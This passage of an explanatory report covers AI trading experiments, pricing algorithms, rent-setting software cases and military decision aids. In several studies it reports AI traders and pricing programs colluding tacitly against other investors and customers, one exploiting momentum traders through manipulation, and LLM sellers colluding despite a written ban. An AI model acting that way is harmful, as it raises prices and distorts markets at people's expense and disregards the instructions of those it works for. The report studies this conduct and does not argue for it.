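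This is good evidence that these models imitate less than people in this setting. They also imitated too little to maximise their profit. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, two earlier buyers have evidently acted on clues that the asset is good, and the price has not yet moved. A trader with one clue that the asset is bad should still buy, because the chance that it is good is 70%. The models often missed such opportunities, and they still tended not to herd when given instructions on how to maximise profit.

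The models' independence was also less robust than the percentages suggest. The original experiment used neutral colours for the clues. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. The result shows that associations learned from human text can override clear instructions, although a trading firm would not mislabel its data on purpose.

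The experiment also leaves out the kind of herding that most worries regulators. Like the correlated traders in the earlier calculation, funds that share a model and data can place the same orders without imitating anyone.

### Bubbles among language models

When a bubble lifts an asset's price far above its value, the price has further to fall once selling starts. In April 2026, two research teams tested whether language models produce bubbles.

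Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a laboratory market first run with people in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of an asset in each of 50 periods, and their average forecast determines the price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98. Traders who are too optimistic therefore see a price close to their forecast, which makes their mistake hard to notice.

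The researchers tried 15 models, six copies at a time. Three models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. Seven others made biased forecasts but produced no bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. The remaining five produced bubbles, four of them every time. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

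Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability, which could project a trend but did not check whether it was justified. Weaker models did not extrapolate well enough to start a bubble, and the strongest usually calculated the right value. One mid-range model, Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off.

Mixing the models made the market less predictable. With six different models, about half of 50 runs had a bubble, some after 25 quiet periods, although only two of the models had produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. The models that had kept to 60 now changed their forecasts to follow the trend. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned about what the other participants would forecast, gained the most from adapting. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it earned an average of 536 per period, while GPT-5 Mini in the same position earned 320.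 Bubbles rose and collapsed faster with Gemini than among six copies of Qwen, and more slowly with GPT-5 Mini.

The payoffs rewarded this behaviour more than a real market would, because participants earned money for accurate forecasts and did not own the asset. A participant who correctly predicted a price of 900 during a bubble was paid well, even though an investor who bought at that price might have been ruined a few periods later.

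Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let the models own and trade shares. Each trader started with four shares and 100 in cash, and the market lasted 20 periods. The shares paid an average dividend of 0.7 and the interest rate was 5%, which made each share worth 14. Ouyang and Sui told the traders this value in the prompt and promised to buy every share for 14 at the end.

Even so, prices on average rose above 14 before falling back. Results varied widely across the 14 models. The typical error was about 0.03 with 20 copies of DeepSeek V3, but almost 11 with Llama 3.1, which was most of the share's value. The newer Llama 3.3 had a typical error of about 0.2, so a bank that tested one version would have learned little about the next.

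As human investors are known to do, the models also expected recent price rises to continue and were more likely to sell shares that had gained in value. But they acted on their own forecasts much more consistently. People often expect a rise and do nothing, and these traders lacked the slack that such inertia provides.

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every trader's prompt. They describe the results as scores for the traders' reasoning, but those scores ran from 0 to 1, so the figures are almost certainly average prices.

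| Instruction to every trader | Average price (true value 14) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.96 |
| Chase price trends | 22.28 |
| Rely less on price trends | 15.44 |
| Believe that a new era justifies high prices | 22.53 |
| Be sceptical of such stories | 14.91 |
| Worry more about losses | 14.09 |

A sentence or two in a prompt could therefore almost triple the overpricing or halve it. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions, which they call cognitive guardrails. But in the last row, strengthening a human bias, the fear of loss, brought the price closest to its true value, so the improvement may have come from general caution rather than from removing errors. More than half of the 20 instructions designed to weaken a habit also had no clear effect. This sensitivity to prompts is also a danger if many firms use one vendor's prompt, because a bad edit would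 affect all of them on the same day.

### Speculators that learn to exploit others

The traders discussed so far harm the market by accident. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes two studies, conducted with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which reinforcement-learning traders profit from making the market work worse.

In the first study, speculators receive information about an asset's value and trade on it. They would gain by trading less. For example, suppose A and B both learn that a share is worth 12 more than its price. Each share either of them buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price.

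| | Units bought, A and B | Rise in price | Profit, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 and 16 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| Only A holds back | 3 and 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 and 20.25 |

When both traders compete, the price moves two thirds of the way to the share's true value. It moves only half of the way when both hold back, so everyone else trades at a less accurate price. Each trader would prefer that only the other held back, so economists expect this restraint to collapse without an agreement.

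The simulated traders sustained this restraint without communicating. When there was little random trading, they learned a trigger strategy. They held back while the price stayed within a certain range and traded aggressively after it left that range, which suggested that one of them had stopped holding back. In the example, a trader who stops holding back gains 2.25 once but loses 2 in each later round of full competition, so two rounds of this punishment make it unprofitable.

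When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms also held back, but for a cruder reason. Aggressive trades had sometimes lost money through bad luck, so the algorithms stopped trying them. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". It resembles the hot stove effect in the fund game, except that here the learners all benefit at other investors' expense. At moderate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked and the collusion disappeared.

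Collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. A forced sale moves the price further when liquidity is poor, so collusion leaves the market less protected against a panic, though it does not cause one.

The second study gave the traders a more advanced form of Q-learning that lets them plan ahead. After good news, they bought until the price rose above the asset's new value. Trend followers pushed it up further, and the Q-learning traders then sold to them as the price came back down. For instance, if the news raised a share's value from 100 to 110, the price might go to 120 before returning to 110. The algorithms again coordinated without communicating, so an investigator would find no messages between them and no stated intention to manipulate the market.

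This scheme works only while there are momentum traders to exploit. The simulated ones keep following the trend however much they lose, but real ones may run out of money, change their rules or notice the pattern. New investors do arrive in rising markets, so the scheme might keep working for some time, though the simulation cannot show how long.

### How far do toy markets carry over?

Goldstein thinks these results are a credible guide to real markets. In experiments with people, researchers worry that participants will behave differently at work than in the laboratory. Goldstein is much less concerned about this with algorithms, because an algorithm does not distinguish between the two settings.

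That is true of a Q-learning program, but the results also depend on the simulated market. The fund investors were sensible until the researchers added default risk, and the speculators stopped colluding when the amount of random trading changed. A real market differs from the simulated ones in many ways at once, so the results could reverse there too.

Even the first half of the argument is doubtful for language models. Saxena and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes used the market's price formula without being given it, and that several advanced models could identify the original experiment. Those models did not simply copy the human results, but their steady forecasts of 60 may be partly due to previous exposure to the problem, and there is no published answer for the value of a real company.

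Several other differences make real panics or collusion less likely than the simulations suggest:

- **Numbers.** Six forecasters or 30 investors can coordinate more easily than thousands of firms with different aims, although a few large firms dominate some markets.
- **Fixed rules.** Nobody in the fund game could charge departing investors for the cost of the asset sales, which would have removed the reason to run.
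- **No supervisors.** Real trading firms have risk limits and staff who can switch a program off, and exchanges can pause trading.
- **No outsiders.** Nobody with cash could enter the simulated markets to buy when prices fell too far.

The strength of another common objection, training time, depends on the type of trading. If each of the fund game's 500,000 episodes were a trading day, training would take almost 2,000 years. A program that makes one decision a second would get through them in about a month. Learned behaviour is therefore more plausible in fast trading than in decisions about redeeming fund shares. Even a fast trader would struggle to justify the roughly 100,000 random choices that each learner made, because many would be expensive with real money. A firm would more likely train its program on old data or in its own simulator, where the program might never trade against the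 rivals it could learn to collude with.

Other omissions make the experiments understate the risk of panics. The simulated investors could not borrow, so none faced a margin call, and each experiment had only one market, so trouble could not spread to others. Few of the experiments mixed AI with human traders. The evidence shows that competent AI traders can produce panics and bubbles without anyone intending it, but not whether they would do so more often than the people and simpler programs they would replace. The most direct comparison with professionals, by Hansen and Lee, favoured the AI.

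### What firms and officials say in late 2026

The Bank of England's 2026 survey showed that firms mostly use AI to support decisions, not to trade on its own. Traders have told Risk.net, a trade publication, that agentic trading is a long way off. Saxena and colleagues cite one small trial from 2025, in which the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade by themselves in real markets, far too little to disturb prices.

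The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the fund experiments, gives a very different figure. Citing a 2025 report by Foucault and others, it puts trading based on machine learning at 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. This probably confuses machine learning with algorithmic trading in general, for which estimates of that size are common. Algorithmic trading need not involve learning, and Waddell & Reed's program did not learn. Goldstein points out that no data show which market participants rely on which algorithms, so it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the share. The claim would be more defensible if it included every trade in which machine learning contributed a forecast. But a fixed program that acts on a learned forecast does not develop its own strategy, so the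 figure is weak evidence of how close markets are to the simulations.

Bank of England officials are concerned about the spread of autonomous trading. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, thought autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new regulation. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Jonathan Hall added on 12 November that the agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system.

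The committee published its own assessment two weeks later. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's concern that agents at different institutions might respond to similar information or interact in ways that amplify volatility and the demand for cash. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives more prominence to cyberattacks and operational failures than to this risk. It also says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

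The simulations support these warnings only as claims about what could happen. The same summary also describes how hedge funds that borrow heavily already pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets, and the Bank's contacts suggest that their selling helped push up French borrowing costs in 2026. Autonomous agents would be joining markets where two ingredients of a panic, heavy borrowing and similar strategies, are already present.

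AI advice may also spread faster than autonomous AI trading. Saxena and colleagues cite a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, and 37% of AI users had used it for investment research and recommendations. Fu and colleagues mention an AI adviser from China's Ant Group that recommends investments to tens of millions of people. If many customers ask the same few models whether to sell during a fall, they could act alike even though each makes the final decision. The experiments on language models are already relevant to this situation, but none of the simulations includes the step between advice and trade, when people may ignore the advice, delay or ask a friend.

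## Do pricing algorithms make sellers compete harder or less?

Faster traders take money from slower ones, so all traders want to speed up, but quick reactions can weaken competition between sellers of goods. If a shop can match any price cut within minutes, its rivals have little reason to cut prices. Evidence from online shops and petrol stations suggests that this happens, mainly where only a few sellers compete. But pricing software can also make prices follow demand, which reduces waste and waiting, and some programs keep undercutting each other.

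### What a price cut is worth

Two shops sell the same kettle at the same price. If one undercuts the other, it earns an extra €100 a day from customers who switch, until the other shop matches the new price. It earns an extra €700 if the other shop takes a week to respond, but only about €1 if the other shop uses a program that checks prices every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

Suppose a shop earns an extra €100 a day by undercutting its rival, until the rival matches the cut. Neither shop is then cheaper than the other, but the lower price costs each of them €10 a day for the next 30 days, or €300 in total. The cut is therefore profitable only if the rival takes more than three days to respond. If the rival uses a pricing program that matches the cut after the shop has earned only €1 extra, the shop does better to leave its price alone. This is one route to tacit collusion, which means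 prices kept above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers.

Quick reactions also make it safer for a seller to raise prices. A shop that raises its price alone loses customers until its rival follows or it reverses the rise. If the loss is €100 a day, a shop that reviews prices weekly could lose €700, while one whose program reverses an unmatched rise after 15 minutes would lose about €1.

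The argument is weaker when rivals don't watch the shop that cuts its price, which may be the case if it is a small newcomer, or when their costs are too high to match the cut. It also weakens as the number of sellers grows, because a shop that undercuts nine rivals can win customers from all of them.

### Sellers with different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which.

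| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | – |
| B | At any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

The fast retailers responded to the slow ones' price changes. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. In the three days after a change, A repriced the same product 13% more often than usual and B 34% more often. The response took two or three days to appear, which is slow for software but still several days before D could change its price again.

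Their model explains why both sides might then charge more. In a simple example, a fast shop resets its price every hour and a slow shop resets its price every week. Each sells 120 units a week, minus 5 for every euro on its own price, plus 4 for every euro on the other shop's price. Supplying the goods costs nothing. If both shops set their prices at the same moment, each would charge €20. But the slow shop knows that if it cuts its price by €1, the fast shop's program will cut its own by 40 cents. That makes cutting less attractive, so the slow shop settles on a higher price, and the fast shop can charge more as well.

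| | Either shop, equal speed | Slow shop, unequal speed | Fast shop, unequal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €20 | €24.71 | €21.88 |
| Units sold | 100 | 84 | 109 |
| Profit | €2,000 | €2,075 | €2,394 |

Both shops earn more than before, at their customers' expense, and neither has threatened to punish the other for cutting prices. The slow shop also has no reason to buy faster software, because catching up would cut its profit back to €2,000. In Brown and MacKay's model, sellers likewise choose different speeds.

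Prices can go higher still if every seller's program responds to its rivals. Suppose the fast shop's program copied the slow shop's price. The slow shop would then set the price for both, and its best choice would be €60, the price a monopolist owning both shops would charge. Brown and MacKay show that simple formulas of this kind can sustain monopoly prices. They add that software could make traditional collusion less stable, because the threat of returning to ordinary competition is a weaker deterrent to cheating when ordinary competition is already profitable.

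In the model fitted to the five retailers, average prices were 5% higher than they would have been if all five had set prices simultaneously. Profits were 10% higher and consumers' gains from buying were 4% lower. These figures depend on the model, because nobody can observe the same retailers with equal technology. Differences in speed fit the price gaps in the data well, but other factors may explain part of a 33% difference. Four of the five retailers have many physical shops, and some customers may pay more to a retailer they already use for prescriptions.

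### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared the stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost, before and after the change.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software spread.

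A simple comparison of stations with and without the software could mislead. A manager might buy the software because a competitor is about to close, and the closure alone would raise margins. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but have little to do with its local competitors.

According to Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper, adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 9% at petrol stations with local competitors, but not at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm, but rose by 28% if both did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents.

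The comparison with local monopolies is the most informative part of the study. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The result for pairs of competing stations suggests that margins rose because the two programs responded to each other.

It is less clear how the programs raised margins. Margins in these markets took about a year to rise, which suggests that the programs, or the people supervising them, gradually learned not to undercut rivals. But Brown and MacKay point out that two programs with fixed price-matching rules could also produce higher margins. Their model predicts some increase even when only one seller automates, but the German pairs showed none in that case. One possible reason is that German stations already changed their prices several times a day, so a single adopter gained little extra speed.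 Some stations may also have been misidentified as adopters, since a station whose manager became more attentive could look like one with new software. No direct evidence has emerged that any brand or software company intended to raise prices this way.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Simulations show more clearly how such learning could work. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that some simulated investors used. The programs could see recent prices but could not communicate. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, two sellers in the main experiment reached about 85%.

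The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded with cuts of its own, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The programs had therefore learned to punish undercutting, as the AI speculators did with their trigger strategy, rather than merely failing to learn how to compete.

Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Profits were about 64% of the way to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56% with four. Differences in the sellers' costs or demand did not remove it either.

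Critics object to the training time, as they do with the AI traders. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which is 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. How the programs learn also affects prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices stayed far closer to the competitive level when programs also calculated what they would have earned from the prices they didn't choose. A program that learns only from the prices it chose can abandon low prices after a few bad results, as some of the AI traders abandoned aggressive trading.

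Language models largely avoid the training problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. Each received its past prices, sales and profits and wrote notes to itself between decisions. The prompts didn't mention collusion, yet the models settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

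Small differences in the prompt's wording changed the prices the models set. They set higher prices when the prompt stressed that the seller should do nothing to undermine its profits, and lower prices when it included the point that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The models' written reasoning often included the goal of avoiding a price war. A shop owner could give the first instruction innocently, since most owners want to protect their profits.

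Models can collude even when they are not copies of one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested six combinations of models, some of them from different companies, in a market where firms choose how much to sell. It found severe collusion in half of 90 runs, and adding a written ban on collusion to the prompt did not reliably help. However, the models were still alike in that they had all learned from much the same kind of human text.

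In a 2026 study by Affonso, described in the same paper, a shopping platform and its sellers colluded without any agreement. The customers were AI shopping agents with predictable biases, and the platform and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited those biases at the customers' expense. Many real customers still compare products themselves, so this result is mainly a warning about markets where AI agents do the buying.

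High prices did not attract new sellers in any of these simulations, though in real markets new sellers often bring high prices down. The German study is better evidence that prices actually rise, but the simulations show more about how they could.

### Prices that follow demand

One argument for pricing algorithms is that they help sellers of goods and services that lose their value quickly. A baker with 20 loaves left at the end of the day earns nothing from them if nobody will pay €3. If software cuts the price to €1.50 at five o'clock, the baker might sell 15 of them, earning €22.50 and feeding people who would have gone without. As with the grocer's forecasts of milk sales, the saving doesn't disappear when other bakers buy the same software. *Dynamic Pricing and Organic Waste Bans* (Sanders, 2024) estimated that letting prices fall as food approached its expiry date would cut a grocery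 chain's waste by about a fifth and raise its margins.

Ride-hailing companies use the same principle in reverse. When many people want a car at once, surge pricing raises fares, which brings out more drivers and leads some passengers to wait or take a bus. If fares stay fixed when demand is high, too few cars are free, so the system sends drivers from farther away, and they complete fewer rides because they spend more time reaching passengers. For example, if trips take 10 minutes, 60 cars can provide about 277 rides an hour when drivers need three minutes to reach each passenger, but only 144 when they need 15.

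Early on New Year's Day 2015, Uber's surge pricing failed in New York for 26 minutes. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko (2015), in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, found that the share of requests that ended in a ride fell below a quarter during the outage. Two of the three worked for Uber, and New Year's Eve is a very favourable night for testing surge pricing.

Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* uses Uber's records from Houston, including ordinary days, to compare surge pricing with a fixed fare chosen for the same market. Surge pricing left passengers better off by about 3.5% of total fares, while drivers lost about 1% and Uber about 0.5%. Passengers at all income levels gained. The comparison relies on a model of how people would have behaved under fixed fares, but the result goes against the common assumption that the company gains at its passengers' expense.

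These benefits come from responding to customers and supplies, while the higher prices in Brown and MacKay's model come from responding to rivals. One program can respond to both. A hotel's software might correctly raise prices for a busy weekend and also avoid undercutting the hotel next door in February. Of the three meanings of efficiency in the contest between A and B, buyers care about the last, whether outsiders gain, and a hotel's higher profit doesn't show whether they do.

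### Price wars and a $24 million book

Some programs do compete hard. If two sellers' programs take turns undercutting each other by 1% every 15 minutes, the price halves in just over 17 hours. Customers benefit until a seller reaches its cost or sets a minimum price. Musolff's research on Amazon's marketplace, where repricing programs are widespread, found that some sellers' programs periodically jumped back to a high price, often at night when few people were shopping. Rivals' programs then raised their prices too, before the undercutting began again. Price wars between programs may therefore be short, and how much customers gain depends on when they buy.

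Pricing programs can also push prices up by mistake, as two booksellers' programs did on Amazon in 2011. Both sellers offered the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. A plausible reason is that the second seller didn't own a copy and wanted the markup to cover the cost of buying one from a competitor if a customer ordered it.

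Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so it grows by roughly 27% a round. The table assumes that the second seller's price starts at $100.

| Round | First seller's price | Second seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 10 | $849 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $9,148 | $11,623 |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

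The real price reached nearly $24 million. Climbing there from $100 would take less than two months at one round of repricing a day, or 13 hours at one round every 15 minutes.

This is the same feedback as in the earlier formula for falling prices, but here it raises them. The first seller charged 0.17% less than the second, so any markup by the second seller above about 0.17% would have made prices grow. With a 1% markup and daily repricing, they would have taken a few years to reach $24 million. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the loop. The mistake did little harm because buyers could choose other copies or other books instead of paying. Two suppliers of an essential part could do more damage with the same formulas, even if they noticed the problem within a day.

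### What the law covers in late 2026

Most legal action in the United States has concerned software that several competitors share. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. This is decision support, and Fortune (2025) notes that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024, mainly alleging that its software used confidential information from competing landlords, such as new leases and expected occupancy, to recommend each one's rents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software also contained "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents.

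RealPage replied that its use of this data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with pricing software cut rents more readily when demand fell and filled more of their flats, as a useful forecasting tool should help them do. But the researchers' test also pointed to coordination between landlords, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings.

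The government and RealPage settled in November 2025, so no trial tested either account. The settlement leaves the software in use but restricts its data and design:

- When it recommends a rent, the software can generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- RealPage can train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
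- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and must set their own conditions for accepting them automatically.
- Any limit on how far rents can rise must apply equally to how far they can fall.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

A court approved RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). Some claims continue, and a group of states has asked a court not to treat the federal settlement as the end of theirs (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

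State legislatures have gone further than the settlement. Lawmakers in 23 states introduced bills on rent-setting software in 2025, according to Clark (2025), in *State Lawmakers' Concern with AI-Based Home Rental Pricing*, though Colorado's governor vetoed one of them. Four states now have laws:

| State | What the law covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Shared pricing algorithms in any industry, when sellers use them as part of an agreement to restrain trade or pressure others to follow their prices | In force |
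| New York | Software that coordinates rents between landlords | Court has blocked part of it for now |
| Connecticut | Rent-setting software | Fines of up to $100,000 for a person and $1 million for a company |
| New Jersey | Software or outside firms that coordinate rents | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

The law firms Baker McKenzie (2026) and DLA Piper (*From rent to retail*, 2026) describe the Connecticut and New Jersey laws in more detail.

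On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked, on free-speech grounds, the provision of New York's law that stopped landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of coordinating software. According to *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026), the judge treated a program's recommendation as commercial speech, so the state must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. The judge called the decision a "close call", and New York has asked the court to reconsider. If the reasoning survives, advice from software could become harder to regulate than prices that software sets by itself, even though a landlord who accepts every recommendation charges the same rents either way.

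Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that the effect of rent-setting software depends on its data and its goals, and that vague state laws create legal risk for harmless products. The RealPage settlement supports the first claim, since it restricts the use of confidential data but not forecasting. The second is harder to assess while the laws are so new.

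All these measures leave a large gap, because algorithms can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. American competition law mainly prohibits agreements, and Perkins Coie, another law firm, notes that a program which merely monitors competitors and reacts to them is often hard to challenge in court. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices across a market without collusion. If the two kettle shops each wrote their own software and gave it only the prices on each other's websites, they would probably break none of the four state laws, even if neither ever cut its price again.

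## Do military decision aids give commanders more time or less?

Armed forces are under strong pressure to speed up because an army that reacts slowly can lose people and territory that it can't win back. Decision aids save time for the staff who use them. They give commanders more time to think if they reveal an attack earlier, and less if they help the enemy attack sooner. Evidence on which effect is larger comes mainly from simulated crises and the 2026 war in Iran, and neither settles the question.

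### From sensor data to a list of targets

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and command that runs on software from the company Palantir. A system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The software puts satellite images, drone footage, radar tracks and intercepted radio signals on one map.
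2. Image-recognition programs label objects. They might mark a shape in a field as a missile launcher and attach a score for how likely the label is to be right.
3. The software ranks the objects as possible targets, using priorities that commanders have set.
4. It suggests a weapon for each target, or drafts several plans for a commander to compare.
5. People approve or reject the targets, and later images show what the strikes hit.

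With decision support, a person still decides. Automated decisions are an older practice in missile defence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that warships have had an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. In this mode, the ship's system shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because a crew would be too slow. Crews have seldom used it in combat.

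### Boyd's loop

Much military thinking about speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. The cycle resembles the decision loops of traders and sellers, but with orienting as a separate step. White (2026), of the US Army War College, explains that Boyd saw an advantage in speed because a side that completes its cycle faster creates new problems before its opponent has dealt with the old ones.

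Suppose a mobile launcher stops for 30 minutes to fire its missiles and then drives away. An attacker that needs 45 minutes to find it, choose a weapon and strike will hit an empty field. If software cuts that to 20 minutes, the strike arrives in time. But if the launcher's crew learns to leave after 15 minutes, the attacker will miss again, and both sides will have less time than before.

American officials and advisers often present speed as decisive. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues that differences in the quality and speed of decisions will determine who wins. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, US regional commander Admiral Brad Cooper said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

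Readers of White's essay replied that Boyd's own theory was more complicated. In Boyd's fuller diagram, orienting affects every other step, including what people notice, and it requires being willing to discard a mistaken picture of the situation. A staff that gets a labelled map sooner has better observations, but it may be no better at noticing a wrong label.

White also worries about systems that act without a human decision once a prediction passes a preset level of confidence, because they remove the stage at which someone might have second thoughts. The examples in use are mostly missile defences and drones that steer themselves for the last part of an attack, and they cover a small part of what armies do.

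### Who gets the time a tool saves?

Suppose country A is preparing to attack country B, and B receives a warning as soon as the preparations start. A needs 24 hours to launch the attack. B's staff need 12 hours to work out what the warning means, and B's leaders have the remaining time to choose a response. Decision aids would cut A's preparations to two hours and B's analysis to one.

| Who has decision aids | Time until the attack | Time B's staff need | Time left for B's leaders |
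|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Only B | 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| Only A | 2 hours | 12 hours | None |
| Both | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Whatever A does, B's leaders have at least as much time with the tool as without it, so B will want it. Yet when both countries have it, B's leaders have one hour, compared with 12 when neither does. A's leaders face the same problem if they fear an attack by B. The whole loss comes from faster attacks, since the leaders of each country would have 23 hours if both countries used software only to interpret warnings.

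The case for the tools is therefore strongest for early warning. If B's satellites revealed A's intentions a day before the preparations began, B's leaders would have 25 hours even against the faster attack. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies saw the preparations and shared their findings with European allies. Scharre expects AI to make it even harder to gather forces for a surprise attack.

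Warning systems also need reliable information. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN that used signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents filled the system with worthless data. Even with accurate data, nobody could test whether attacks happen 70% of the time when a system puts the chance at 70%, because surprise attacks are too rare.

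Decision aids could also reduce mistakes in identifying targets. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The US Navy found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. Software that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers. But automated identification can also fail. Scharre cites incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence systems hit friendly aircraft.

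A lower error rate can still lead to more errors. If analysts wrongly identify 2% of 100 targets a day, the force makes two mistaken strikes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the force hit 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten. Defenders of the software could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner, which would be a good argument if true.

### Better estimates and the causes of war

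Decision aids might prevent some wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree in advance on the likely result and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose A and B both claim territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30, so both would prefer any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

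Now suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while B thinks A's chance is only 50%. A won't accept less than 70 and B won't give up more than 60, so they fight. In general, the two sides can't agree if each is optimistic and their estimates of A's chance differ by more than the combined cost of the war, which here is 20 percentage points. If better analysis brought the estimates to 70% and 55%, A would accept 60 and B would give up as much as 65, so they could settle.

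Fearon's explanation of why estimates differ suggests that better analysis can help only so much. States have an incentive to hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their strength, since looking strong gets them a better deal. AI may add to the uncertainty. A government can count an opponent's tanks and aircraft, but as Scharre points out, it can hardly tell without fighting whose software directs a swarm of drones better. Governments may also overestimate their own AI. Scharre thinks AI could either raise or lower the overall risk of war.

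Fearon also showed that accurate estimates are not enough to prevent war when attacking first is a large advantage. Suppose both sides know that A has a 60% chance of winning an ordinary war, but whichever side strikes first improves its own chance by 15 percentage points. After subtracting 10 for the losses from fighting, A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from striking first, and B expects 55 − 10 = 45. A will therefore accept no less than 65 out of 100, but B will leave it no more than 55, so no agreement satisfies both.

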